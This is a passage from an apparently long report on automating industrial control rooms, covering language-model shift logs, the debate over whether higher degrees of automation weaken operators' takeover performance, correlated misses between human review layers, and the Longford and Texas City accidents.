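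He may not get that half hour. The same research group later observed 11 operators for about 88 hours at a more automated plant. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that the operators regulated their workload to keep it manageable, and that computer-based control rooms required more knowledge of the interface. Time saved on the log could therefore go into closer monitoring, managing screens or, if the firm cuts a post, covering a colleague's area.

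A plant can automate its operating log and still have people inspect the equipment in person. *Recommendations for Developing Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators' Visual Inspection Rounds* (2025) describes the daily visual rounds that nuclear field operators still make to find deviations. IAEA's *OSART Good Practices*, a collection from the UN nuclear agency's safety reviews, praises an arrangement that its inspectors saw at Balakovo 4 in Russia in 2008. Field operators there carried hand-held thermometers and vibration meters on their rounds, and the readings went straight to a computer, so nobody had to copy them by hand. The computer showed trends, which let staff schedule repairs before serious damage occurred.

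### From sensor to signature

Vendors already sell digital shift logs that are filled in automatically from the control system, and logbooks that turn speech into text. Bishop and colleagues describe a way to combine the two kinds of input. They built it for a computer game, so this report uses the night shift at the chemical plant only to illustrate how the same steps would work, and fail, in a plant.

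At six in the morning, the software has the night's vibration readings, alarms and completed work orders. The operator says into his handheld that the duty pump sounds rough at high flow and that the day shift should go easy on it until the standby is back. He also smelled hot oil near the motor at three o'clock, but he forgets to mention it. No sensor measures smell, so the software never receives that observation and can't include it in the log.

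The program then turns both inputs into short facts, each with its source attached. Fixed rules convert the sensor data, and a language model converts the speech. The facts have to fit set categories, such as where something is or what it needs, and advice like "go easy on it" fits none of them. In the game experiment, an average of 35 per cent of the clauses in people's handover reports contained such advice, which the program discarded or sidelined.

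Then the program compares the two sets of facts. It flags two facts only if they cannot both be true, as when one person appears to be in two rooms at once, and it keeps both. A pump can sound rough and still have a normal vibration reading, so the program would probably not flag that pair, but an experienced operator would take it as a reason to check the sensor.

After that, later events cancel earlier ones. In the game, a patient's need for medicine disappears from the list once the patient receives it. Suppose the plant's version cancels "standby out of service" when the fitters close their work order. If they close it at five but the pump's manual valves are still shut, the draft lists the pump as available even though it cannot move any water.

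A language model turns the remaining facts into a paragraph and may add invented ones. At the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, Sulc and colleagues found that summaries contained invented content, especially when smaller models wrote them. A model can also misclassify a genuine entry. *Plant Memory* (2026), which tests software that extracts failure histories from maintenance work orders, describes a language model that took the label "Preventive" literally and classed real wear failures as planned work.

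A log summary can also match the recorded readings and still be wrong. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on software logs, holds that a summary is useful only if it stays faithful to concrete evidence. But if a vibration sensor has come loose from the pump casing, a faithful summary of its readings will show normal vibration all night. In April 2024, according to the Berkeley laboratory's logbook, staff returned a beam position monitor to service because its readings looked reasonable. Two days later, one channel began to read far too low, and the false position was enough to break an automatic correction system. The useful log entry identifies the instrument as the source of the error, which a copy of the readings alone would not do.

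The operator gets a draft that says the duty pump is running with normal vibration and the standby is available. He signs it if nothing looks wrong. He would need to remember the valves to catch the error about the standby, and to have listened to the pump to question "normal". His signature is a check only if he has some evidence from outside the draft, and a fully automated log removes one of the main occasions for getting it. *Plant Memory* says its main operational risk is the lack of any user study of how technicians engage with verification.

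### What researchers have measured

Very few published studies measure how accurate language-model shift logs are in working plants or how much time they save. Bishop and colleagues note that the documentation for industrial handover tools comes largely from industry materials rather than peer-reviewed evaluations. Their experiment, which used 13 students, is the closest controlled comparison.

Each student spent ten minutes playing a game loosely based on a hospital floor, fetching items and carrying messages for five patients. A memory puzzle interrupted the game halfway through. The student then had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The software logged movements and deliveries but not what the characters said. The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would leave a successor to do, plus a penalty for false information. They chose by hand to multiply that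 penalty by three. Nobody continued the game from any of the reports.

| Report | Language model | Cost of false information (median) | Total cost (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | none | 136 | 1,151 |
| System log only, processed in steps | GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 275 |
| Both sources, processed in steps | GPT-4.1 mini | 46 | 370 |
| Both sources, summarised directly | GPT-4.1 mini | 180 | 773 |
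| Both sources, processed in steps | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 233 |
| Both sources, summarised directly | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 203 |

With the older model, a direct summary kept the students' mistakes and added new ones. Processing the sources in steps reduced the penalty for false information to about a quarter of the direct summary's. With the newer model, this advantage disappeared, and the direct summary had the lowest total penalty of all. Complaints about invented content in logs, including the one from Berkeley in 2025, therefore go out of date quickly.

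The system log contained no false information because the game had no broken sensors. Plants have many, so this result needs more caution. Without broken sensors in the game, the experiment also cannot show how often human remarks would correct log errors caused by faulty instruments, which may be the most valuable use of such remarks.

The results are worse for maintenance records. In *Plant Memory*, a language model identified how equipment had failed in 55.4 per cent of work orders, against 88.9 per cent for hand-written rules. When the developers let the model override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the history, and the system's first diagnosis was right in 75.0 per cent of cases, down from 82.1 per cent. However, the work orders were synthetic, and the developers wrote the rules alongside the vocabulary used to generate the orders, which favours the rules. *Plant Memory* recommends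 a test on 50 to 100 hand-labelled orders from a real plant.

Some studies don't measure accuracy. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 15 customer-support cases and scored the summaries by their mathematical similarity to the originals. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. "The standby is available" and "the standby is not available" would probably score as very similar, even though they contradict each other. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes GPT-4o correctly working out from 31 live measurements that a test rig produced no power because its control rod was fully inserted, not because of a malfunction. The demonstration is encouraging but doesn't give an error rate.

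*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its prototype, which raises alarms but does not summarise them, produced one false and one redundant alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy machine signals. The high scores for summaries come from cloud computing, where *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports 98.5 per cent accuracy in judging whether an alert needs action and 90.5 per cent in naming the root cause. Cloud operators can check such answers against detailed incident reports, which a control room would first have to compile.

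Sulc and colleagues say that operators at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, spend significant time writing shift summaries by hand, but don't say how many hours. Fully automated shift reports were still only planned there in 2025. The measured time savings come from medicine, where Bishop and colleagues cite a deployment across several hospitals that reduced documentation time. Language models drafted the nursing handovers, and nurses had to verify every draft.

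### Three ways to divide the work

In the first design, the software writes the log and a person signs it. This probably saves the most time, and the hospital deployment shows that it can work well enough for people to use. In other medical research that Bishop and colleagues cite, emergency staff reviewed AI-drafted handover summaries and found omissions and mischaracterisations. Those staff knew they were taking part in an evaluation, and an operator at the end of a twelve-hour night shift may read less closely.

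The operator can instead write the log first, recording what he saw and heard, and the software can then flag where the plant data disagree. In the game, comparing the students' reports with the system log removed many misremembered names and places. Bishop and colleagues suggest showing such discrepancies to the outgoing worker before the report is final, though they have not tested this. The operator would commit to his own account before seeing the software's version, then get immediate feedback on his understanding of the plant.

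This second design takes more time, and people cut corners when information is hard to get. Junior doctors in one study relied on memory for facts that took longer to look up, and made more errors in preparing handovers. The checker may also lead a tired operator to delete the only correct statement in the log, if it responds to "sounds rough" with "vibration normal". A safer version would keep his original wording and let him add to it.

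A third option is for the machine to record the readings while a person interprets them, noting what changed, what is worrying and what the next shift should check. Bishop and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the system establishes the current state, people supply intent, causes and warnings, and the report quotes them verbatim, labelled as unconfirmed by any log. A fixed form may help, since structured handovers have reduced medical errors in hospitals. But an operator can write "all steady" from a trend screen without getting up, so this design also needs a round like the one at Balakovo.

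None of this research measured how any of the three designs affects an operator's skill. It tested claims about what reports contain, and most of the reports came from students playing a game. It is plausible that making rounds to take readings keeps operators alert to drift, that explaining a reading exercises more knowledge than approving one, and that automated logs hide inexperience. At Jefferson Lab, graduate students and specialists describe the same event differently, and the laboratory wants language models to fill in the details that people leave out. That would improve the record, but a supervisor could no longer tell from an entry what a trainee had failed to notice.

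On present evidence, the third design with regular rounds looks like the best default, with the second for the few machines whose failure would be dangerous. A plant could test that choice cheaply by giving different crews different designs for six months. At the end of a shift, a supervisor would turn off the screens and ask each operator which equipment is out of service, which alarms are still active and which readings have drifted during the shift. This would show how well each crew had kept track of the plant's condition, but not whether operators could still recognise a bad bearing.

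## How operators notice a fault and take over

Even an operator who knows every active alarm and out-of-service pump still has to act when something fails. At the chemical plant, the duty cooling-water pump begins to lose flow at 3:30 a.m., while the fitters have the standby pump dismantled. The operator has to notice the falling flow, work out the cause, choose a response and carry it out before the reactor overheats.

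These four steps share one time limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant can go twelve minutes without enough cooling water. If the operator needs four minutes to find the cause, two to choose a response and three to carry it out, he has to notice the problem within the first three. Automation can save him time at every step. Researchers disagree about whether automation also makes operators worse at taking over when it fails, partly because one side relies mostly on experiments with students and the other on experiments in nuclear control rooms.

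### What automation does to each step

Machines have long helped people notice faults. An alarm system continuously monitors thousands of readings at once, but it covers only the faults for which somebody installed a sensor and chose a threshold. If a pump fails while its flow meter is stuck at the usual value, no flow alarm sounds. The operator then finds out from the reactor temperature several minutes later, unless he heard the pump fail.

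Diagnostic software can combine readings faster than an operator can. Suppose it suggests a failing bearing because flow is falling and the pump motor is drawing more current than usual. A blocked strainer would also reduce the flow, but the motor would then usually draw less current. An operator who knows this can check the suggestion in seconds, but one who doesn't can only accept it or start again from the raw readings in the time left.

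At the third step, the software may list possible responses, recommend one or choose one itself. Here it might recommend cutting the feed to the reactor. If the operator chooses without a recommendation, he has to think about how much heat the reactor is producing and how long the remaining flow will last. If he only has to confirm a recommendation, he can skip that reasoning, but he will need it if the recommendation is wrong.

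Finally, the software may move the valves. It does this faster and more consistently than a person, but someone who takes over halfway through has to find out which valves it has already moved.

The way the automation fails also changes his job. If it simply stops, he knows he has to take over. If it keeps running on a bad reading, its alarms, diagnosis and advice may all be wrong, and nothing on the screen shows this. It may also work as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee. For example, the software might respond to low flow by starting the standby pump and waiting two minutes for pressure to build. Because that pump is in pieces, the wait would waste a sixth of the available time. In aviation, bad readings and unforeseen situations have both contributed to accidents.

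### The lumberjack effect

The degree of automation describes how much of this work the machine does. Software that diagnoses a fault ranks above software that only raises an alarm, and software that also chooses the response ranks higher still. Within a step, software that acts without asking ranks above software that offers options. There is no agreed way to rank some systems against each other, such as one that does the whole diagnosis but makes no decisions and one that does a little of both.

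In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a prediction about this ranking. They predict that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but that when it fails, people who had more of it do worse because they have lost track of the situation. The researchers compare this to felling trees: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Three of the four had helped to test the prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

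The experiments measured different things, from the time people took to identify a fault to the accuracy of their decisions, and few reported how large their effects were. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, by degree of automation and by performance, and counted two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree.

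Three conditions with no ties give three pairs to compare. If the more automated condition did better in every pair, tau is +1. If it did better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. A tau of 0 means performance did not consistently rise or fall with more automation. The researchers then averaged tau across the experiments.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
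|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages fit the lumberjack prediction, but tau measures how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. If more automation delayed people's response to a breakdown by two seconds in one experiment and two minutes in another, both results would count equally, provided both were statistically significant. The difference would matter a great deal in a plant. The 11 experiments that measured awareness also disagreed. Five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

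The meta-analysis also looked for the point at which the harm becomes serious. Six experiments compared software that only gathered or analysed information with software that also helped to choose an action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, a much sharper trade-off than in the full set. This evidence suggests that operators lose little when software tells them a bearing is probably failing, but cope much worse without the software if it has also been telling them what to do. This may be because choosing an action makes people work through the situation, which helps them if they later have to continue alone.

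This would be a useful rule for designers, but the evidence for it is thin. The −0.90 comes from the only two of those six experiments in which people took over by hand after a complete breakdown, and both were by members of the team that did the meta-analysis. The researchers also found no safe middle level. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, although keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions probably kept that risk fairly low.

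### A test with licensed nuclear crews

Most people in these experiments were students who had just learned the task. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operators by reanalysing a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. The operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the behaviour of the whole plant.

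Eight crews of three operators used a computerised procedure system to work through the step-by-step instructions that nuclear crews follow for tests and emergencies. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

Crews worked with the pressure relief system, whose valves open to release steam and should then close again. For about the first half hour, the crew ran a routine test that opened and closed 16 pilot valves, the small valves that operate the main ones. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not move on to its next step. The crew had to recognise the problem and close a second valve, the block valve, to stop the loss of steam. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant followed, such as a leak or an electrical failure, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events required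 the relief system again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve while handling other problems. Each crew did this four times, with a different valve and a different disturbance each time.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's slides on their simulator research, lists the effect sizes as partial eta-squared. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores associated with the condition, after the analysis removes stable differences between participants.

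| Measure | What happened as automation increased | Partial eta-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Response time to the fault | No detectable effect | not reported |
| Handling of the fault | No detectable effect | not reported |
| Workload | No detectable effect | not reported |
| Awareness of the situation | Improved | 0.30 |
| Cooperation with the automation, as operators rated it | Worsened | 0.41 |
| Out-of-the-loop difficulties, as operators rated them | Worsened | 0.20 |

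The improvement in awareness contradicts the lumberjack prediction, but the figure of 0.30 comes from a test for a steady upward trend across the four conditions. The test for any difference between the conditions was borderline (p = 0.05) and gives only about 0.11 on the same scale. The figures for the operators' own ratings come from this broader test. When the same test is used for both, the operators' complaints about the automation were a stronger effect than the gain in their awareness.

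The slides describe other simulator studies that did not show the expected harm. In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the data for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop, flagging 17 probable cases and classing 127 as in the loop. After process experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

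In another experiment, run by the French electricity company EDF in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as predicted. They were also expected to worsen performance after a failure, but had no effect on it. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system. Some may have relied on it too little for its degree of automation to matter.

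### Why the two sides disagree

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the nuclear experiment. The most important is that the automation didn't fail. A valve in the plant stuck open, but the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about people whose automation disappears or gives them wrong advice. People may well manage faults better when an assistant does more to help them, as long as it keeps working.

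The operator with the failing pump faces a different test when the diagnostic software correctly points to the bearing than when it reports a healthy pump and he has to realise that it is wrong. The nuclear experiment was much closer to the first case, although the stuck valve also prevented the procedure system from continuing. The crew therefore lost some of the system's help, which may matter to an operator regardless of which component broke. But the experiment did not test whether crews could catch a wrong instruction, and the lower review layer exists largely to catch the automation's own mistakes.

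The second objection is about how awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important a set of plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They prefer methods that test what operators know about the plant's current state, typically by pausing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking for values. However, pausing interrupts the work that the experiment is supposed to reproduce. Jamieson and Skraaning defend their questionnaire by noting that it had picked up differences between scenarios in another experiment. That makes it a reasonable measure of whether operators understood what had happened, but weak evidence of what they knew in the minute the valve stuck, when an operator has to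 act.

Wickens and colleagues also say that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which matched the prediction. Experienced operators may sense that they would have had trouble if one more thing had gone wrong, even when their results don't show it. The ratings may instead reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system, and people often misjudge their own performance. Still, managers would be unwise to ignore such complaints from a plant's best crews just because response times looked normal.

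The fourth objection is that eight crews are too few to rule out an effect. By a standard calculation, an experiment with eight crews and two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is somewhat larger than its standard deviation across crews. Automation might, for example, slow the crews by 30 seconds on average, which might matter a lot in a reactor. If that delay had a standard deviation of a minute across crews, the experiment would probably miss it.

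Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding equivalent data from two more scenarios. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70), and they estimated that the larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This makes a large effect unlikely in this kind of task. A smaller effect could still exist, and more data on sticking valves cannot show how the crews would respond to bad advice.

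The last objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. At most, it could show that one side of the trade-off was missing.

The study's design also made the failures less surprising than real ones, because after the first stuck valve a crew had good reason to expect another. People often miss the first failure of reliable automation and do better on the next, so repeating failures may hide how much harm automation does at the first one, when the harm is greatest. Even so, some crews never thought of the block valve, and others took longer to use it in later scenarios because they had other problems to deal with. Many of the student experiments also repeated failures, so this weakness is not a reason to prefer them.

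Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answer the criticism by questioning whether students can stand in for operators. Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Those four tested airline pilots, air traffic controllers and two groups of military personnel. More automation improved the pilots' routine performance, worsened that of one military group, and had no measurable effect on that of the controllers or the other military group. Three of the four experiments measured awareness, and none found a loss. The meta-analysis had checked whether experts differed from students and found no sign that they did, but it included so few experts that it was unlikely to detect a difference.

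There are good reasons to expect students and licensed operators to differ. A student who has practised a task for a few hours knows little about it beyond what the automation shows, so has almost nothing to fall back on when the automation fails. A licensed operator knows how the plant behaves and has practised handling failures. According to *Novices as models of expert operators*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to require plants to have simulators for operating tests and for retraining licensed staff. The Halden crews may have trained under other rules, but they were licensed professionals.

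If that explains the result, it would mean that well-trained crews can cope with a high degree of automation. This is less reassuring for other industries, because a factory or small chemical plant may have no simulator to train on. The night operator there could have far more experience than a student and still never have practised handling the loss of both cooling pumps.

The tasks also differ. In a laboratory, researchers can switch on one more function and hold everything else constant. Real plants have layers of automatic devices that act at different times. Controllers hold temperatures steady, interlocks block dangerous actions, and protection systems shut equipment down. In a 1998 Halden experiment, process experts classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications by measuring how many devices were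 active, for how long, and how much the operators did by hand. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

People outside nuclear power have found such rankings difficult too. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that defined a simple scale of automation levels for their pilots and later dropped it, because pilots combined the autopilot's functions in ways that did not fit a single scale. At a petroleum industry workshop in 2014, nobody reported finding the levels useful for designing automated drilling. Plant staff can still use the research without knowing the plant's overall level of automation. They can list the decisions in a procedure and identify the ones the operator still makes. That would show whether the software has moved from diagnosing faults to choosing responses.

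Wickens and colleagues accept that few of their 18 experiments involved real operators, and they call the question open for complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning stand by their sceptical conclusion. The nuclear studies make it hard to claim that more automation always makes expert crews slower or less aware, but they largely did not test the more worrying case, in which the automation is wrong and the crew has to notice. Until someone runs that test with professional crews, cautious plant managers should assume that the laboratory pattern could apply to their crews. They can let software gather readings and suggest causes, and have the operator choose the response when a wrong choice would be dangerous and there is time to think.

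The experiments on both sides measured how people performed in a session with a given system, so they cannot settle what happens to skill over a career. The students had little skill to lose. The nuclear operators were already licensed when they used an unfamiliar procedure system in a simulator, so they may have been "riding on" their existing skills, in Bainbridge's phrase. No participant had spent fifteen years in a control room while rarely choosing a response. To study such operators, researchers would have to follow crews for years or compare similar crews with different histories of manual work.

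### When both layers miss the same fault

The experiments follow a single operator or crew. An oversight sandwich has two groups of reviewers, so one group may catch a fault that the other misses. This helps less if both groups tend to miss the same faults.

In an example with invented figures, the software at the chemical plant produces eight faulty entries in its schedule and log overnight. The maintenance engineer, who is the upper review layer, misses half of them, and the operator, who is the lower layer, also misses half. If their misses are independent, the chance that both people miss a given entry is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so on average two of the eight faulty entries go undetected.

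Misses are unlikely to be fully independent. If both layers miss a share p of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is r, the joint miss rate is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, that gives 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.40. Now 3.2 of the eight entries go undetected, although neither person has become worse at the job. The last column of the table shows how the operator does on only the entries the engineer missed.

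| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss an entry | Entries that slip through, out of 8 | Operator's miss rate on entries the engineer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.325 | 2.6 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the operator still catches half of all faulty entries, but only a fifth of those the engineer missed. The second check is therefore much weaker on the faults that matter most at that point, even though the firm may believe it is as good as the first.

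Shared data is the most obvious cause of correlated errors. If the duty pump's vibration sensor has come loose, the engineer and the operator read the same wrong number, even though they work in different places and at different times. A third reviewer looking at the same trend would help very little.

Shared trust can produce the same result even when good evidence is available. If the software has been right for months, the engineer may approve its plan quickly. The operator sees the software's verdict and her approval, and reasonably assumes that she has looked into the plan. But she may have been counting on someone to inspect the pump before the work began, so each relies on a check that the other has not really made. Some faults are also hard for anybody to spot, such as an error that appears only when someone compares two entries in different lists. Such faults increase the correlation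 even if both reviewers are careful and work separately.

Reducing the correlation between reviewers' misses can help more than making each reviewer somewhat better. If training cut each reviewer's miss rate from 50 to 40 per cent but left the correlation at 0.6, about 2.4 entries would get past both instead of 3.2. If both still missed half but did so independently, the figure would fall to two. Rounds with a hand-held meter, and notes the operator writes before he sees the software's assessment, would help because they supply evidence that doesn't come from the software. The engineer could see which checks the operator will make and which he can't, so she doesn't rely on him to find a conflict between two scheduled jobs.

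A plant can estimate the correlation between the engineer's and the operator's misses by having them separately review a training copy of the schedule and log that contains known errors. If each misses 40 out of 80 errors and 32 of those are the same, the joint miss rate is 0.40 and the correlation is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.25, or 0.6. Eight errors would be too few, because one lucky catch would change the result a lot. A second round, in which the operator sees the engineer's approvals, would show how much of the overlap comes from trusting the engineer.

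The correlation can also be negative, as in the first row of the table, if the two layers are good at finding different faults. For example, the engineer might spot clashes in the schedule, and the operator might notice that a pump sounds rough.

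## Accidents in which people around the automation missed the fault

Shared blind spots are hard to measure in a working plant, but investigators can sometimes reconstruct them after an accident. They did so after explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, in September 1998, at a refinery in Texas City in March 2005, and at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. At each site, those who planned or supervised the work and those who watched the process all missed a danger that built up over hours.

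People at these sites did much the same work as the two review layers in an oversight sandwich, although none of the sites used modern AI. Longford had pneumatic controllers from 1969 alongside a newer computer system, Texas City had a conventional computerised control system, and Buncefield had software that displayed tank levels and sounded alarms.

### Longford, 1998

Esso's Gas Plant 1 at Longford chilled raw gas and passed it through oil that absorbed some of its components. A separate flow of hot oil then warmed the cold mixture. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, which relies heavily on an earlier Royal Commission, describes what happened when the hot oil stopped flowing.

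During the night before 25 September, an unusually large amount of liquid collected in one vessel until its level rose higher than the instruments could measure. This upset the equipment downstream, and an automatic switch shut down the oil pumps because the flow was too low. The two operators involved did not know how to bypass the switch, and the pumps stayed off for hours. The Royal Commission thought that restarting them within a reasonable time would probably have prevented the accident.

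Cold liquid kept flowing. A heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C may have cooled to −48°C, and a neighbouring one began to leak because the cold distorted its joints. At 11 a.m. staff decided to shut the plant down, and they later restarted the warm oil to try to stop the leak. By then the cold had made the first exchanger's steel brittle, and the sudden heat cracked it at about 12:26 p.m. Vapour drifted about 170 metres to gas-fired heaters and ignited. The explosion killed Peter Wilson, the most senior person on site that day, and John Lowery, the acting mechanical supervisor. It also injured eight others and cut off gas to about 1.4 million households, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*.

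Operators and supervisors could see the leak and knew that the equipment was abnormally cold, but they did not know that the cold made it dangerous to restart the flow of warm oil. The judge who sentenced Esso in 2001 said that only one man, a maintenance fitter named Vandersteen, had understood the danger. He had learned about it in the Navy, and he left the area immediately before the explosion. His colleagues could see much the same things but lacked his training. This is unusually direct evidence that knowledge mattered, although it comes from one man's testimony.

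The Royal Commission similarly blamed the disaster mainly on Esso's management, particularly inadequate training of operators and supervisors, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999). *Gas commission highlights safety problems* (Spindler, 1999), a report for a left-wing weekly, describes testimony from a control-room operator with 17 years at Esso who said nobody had taught him the minimum safe temperatures for the equipment.

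The accident therefore happened mostly because Esso had never taught operators about cold steel, rather than because they had lost a skill. It is not a clear case of never-skilling either, because there is no sign that more manual work would have taught them about it. The exchanger was hot in normal operation, so even decades of routine work might not have shown them what happened when it froze.

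Engineers might have recognised the danger at Esso's Longford plant, but they no longer worked nearby. According to Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, Esso had moved them in 1992 to Melbourne, about two hours away by road. Part of their job was to check that the plant stayed within safe limits. An Esso manager told the Commission that they could still do this because a computer system sent them current and past data, and that the plant manager was himself an engineer. But only about 30 per cent of Gas Plant 1's instrumentation fed that system, and the plant manager was absent on the day of the explosion.

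The Commission did not accept that remote data and a telephone were enough once the engineers had moved off site. Before the move, operators had picked up engineering knowledge by talking casually with the engineers, who in turn had learned what went on in the plant. The Commission concluded that the move "appears to have had a lasting impact on operational practices", and that no experienced engineer was at Longford on the day of the accident. Esso had not assessed the risk of moving them. It had also cut the number of supervisors and given operators more responsibility, though the commissioners found it difficult to say how far this contributed to the accident.

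Information was also lost between shifts. A temperature control valve had been malfunctioning for at least ten days, and someone had written on a notice board that it had seized, but the downstream section's operator apparently did not know.

### Texas City, 2005

While restarting a distillation tower after maintenance, the crew at BP's Texas City refinery had a level reading that was wrong but believable. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the startup almost minute by minute in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

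The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only about five feet near the bottom. During the night shift of 22–23 March, the crew filled the tower until the gauge read 99 per cent. An alarm connected to the gauge sounded at 3:09 a.m. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and nobody noticed that it had failed. The true level was already 13 feet, above the gauge's range.

The operator who had filled the tower went home about an hour before his shift ended. He gave a brief account to a colleague who had not done the work, and the log had a single line about it. The investigators quote that line in two different wordings, neither of which includes a level or the completed steps. The night crew had also filled the connected pipes and heat exchangers, but the day operator took the entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid.

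There were two more miscommunications that morning. Shift directors left a meeting understanding that the startup would not go ahead, because the storage tanks were thought to be full, but nobody told the crew. The day operator believed he had been told not to send the tower's heavier product to storage, while his colleague thought he had said this about the lighter product. The operator closed the outlet valve, and liquid then flowed into the tower for about three hours with little or none coming out.

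| Time | Level on the gauge (feet) | Actual level, calculated afterwards (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 | 158 |

The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up and liquid moved into the other equipment, so the falling reading looked right to him. He also took the second alarm's silence as confirmation. The poor handover probably made the reading more convincing, because he didn't know the other equipment was already full. Nobody could check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for several years.

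He could still have caught the error by comparing the flows into and out of the tower. At 10:10 a.m., the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was false, but even if it had been right, the tower would have been gaining (20,000 − 4,100)/24, or about 660 barrels an hour. A falling level made little sense unless that liquid was going somewhere else. But the two flows were on different screens, the software did not compare them, and BP's training had not covered how to do this calculation or why it mattered.

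The operator was running three units alone, a job that BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when nothing unusual was happening. An internal review in 2001 had called for two operators during startups, but managers had not applied this to the tower's section. The only supervisor on shift with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and two experienced technicians were working elsewhere. The operator had also worked 29 days in a row, sleeping five to six hours a night.

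The absent supervisor phoned shortly after 1 p.m. The rising liquid had increased the pressure in the tower, and he suggested opening a valve to relieve it. He and the crew did not discuss whether the tower was overfull. Like the operator, he responded to the pressure rather than its cause, although he had far more experience than most people on the unit. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled out of the top of the tower, and about six minutes later the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

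The upper review layer had also missed chances before the startup. Supervisors knew that the level gauge needed repair but postponed the work because there was too little time. One of them told technicians to stop checking alarms, then initialled a form marking the checks complete. A trainee signed off other steps as instructed, without knowing whether anyone had done them.

Broken equipment and missing information misled the crew, heavy workload and probable fatigue made the mistake harder to spot, and training had not taught them a check they needed. The training department that served Texas City and BP's other local sites lost half its budget between 1998 and 2004, and its staff fell from 28 to eight. Operators of this unit had no simulator, although an earlier accident investigation had recommended considering simulators for all control-room operators. A simulator might have helped, but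 only if its scenarios had included a tower that was filling while its gauge reading fell.

Operators had also learned from ordinary practice to keep the level high. They knew that too little liquid in the tower could damage the furnace, so they often filled the tower above the range of the gauge. Over 19 startups in five years, the level exceeded the high alarm setting 65 times and triggered the low alarm only nine times. Each earlier startup had seemed to confirm that a high level was harmless. Bainbridge argued that people learn a process by acting and seeing whether they were right, but here the operators had seen good results only because they were lucky.

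### Buncefield, 2005

Control-room staff at Buncefield had dealt with a faulty gauge many times before it contributed to an explosion. Although their job title was supervisor, they were the lower layer of review, watching the tanks and responding to alarms. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority (the two regulators then responsible for major-hazard sites in England and Wales), describes how two protections failed separately on the same night.

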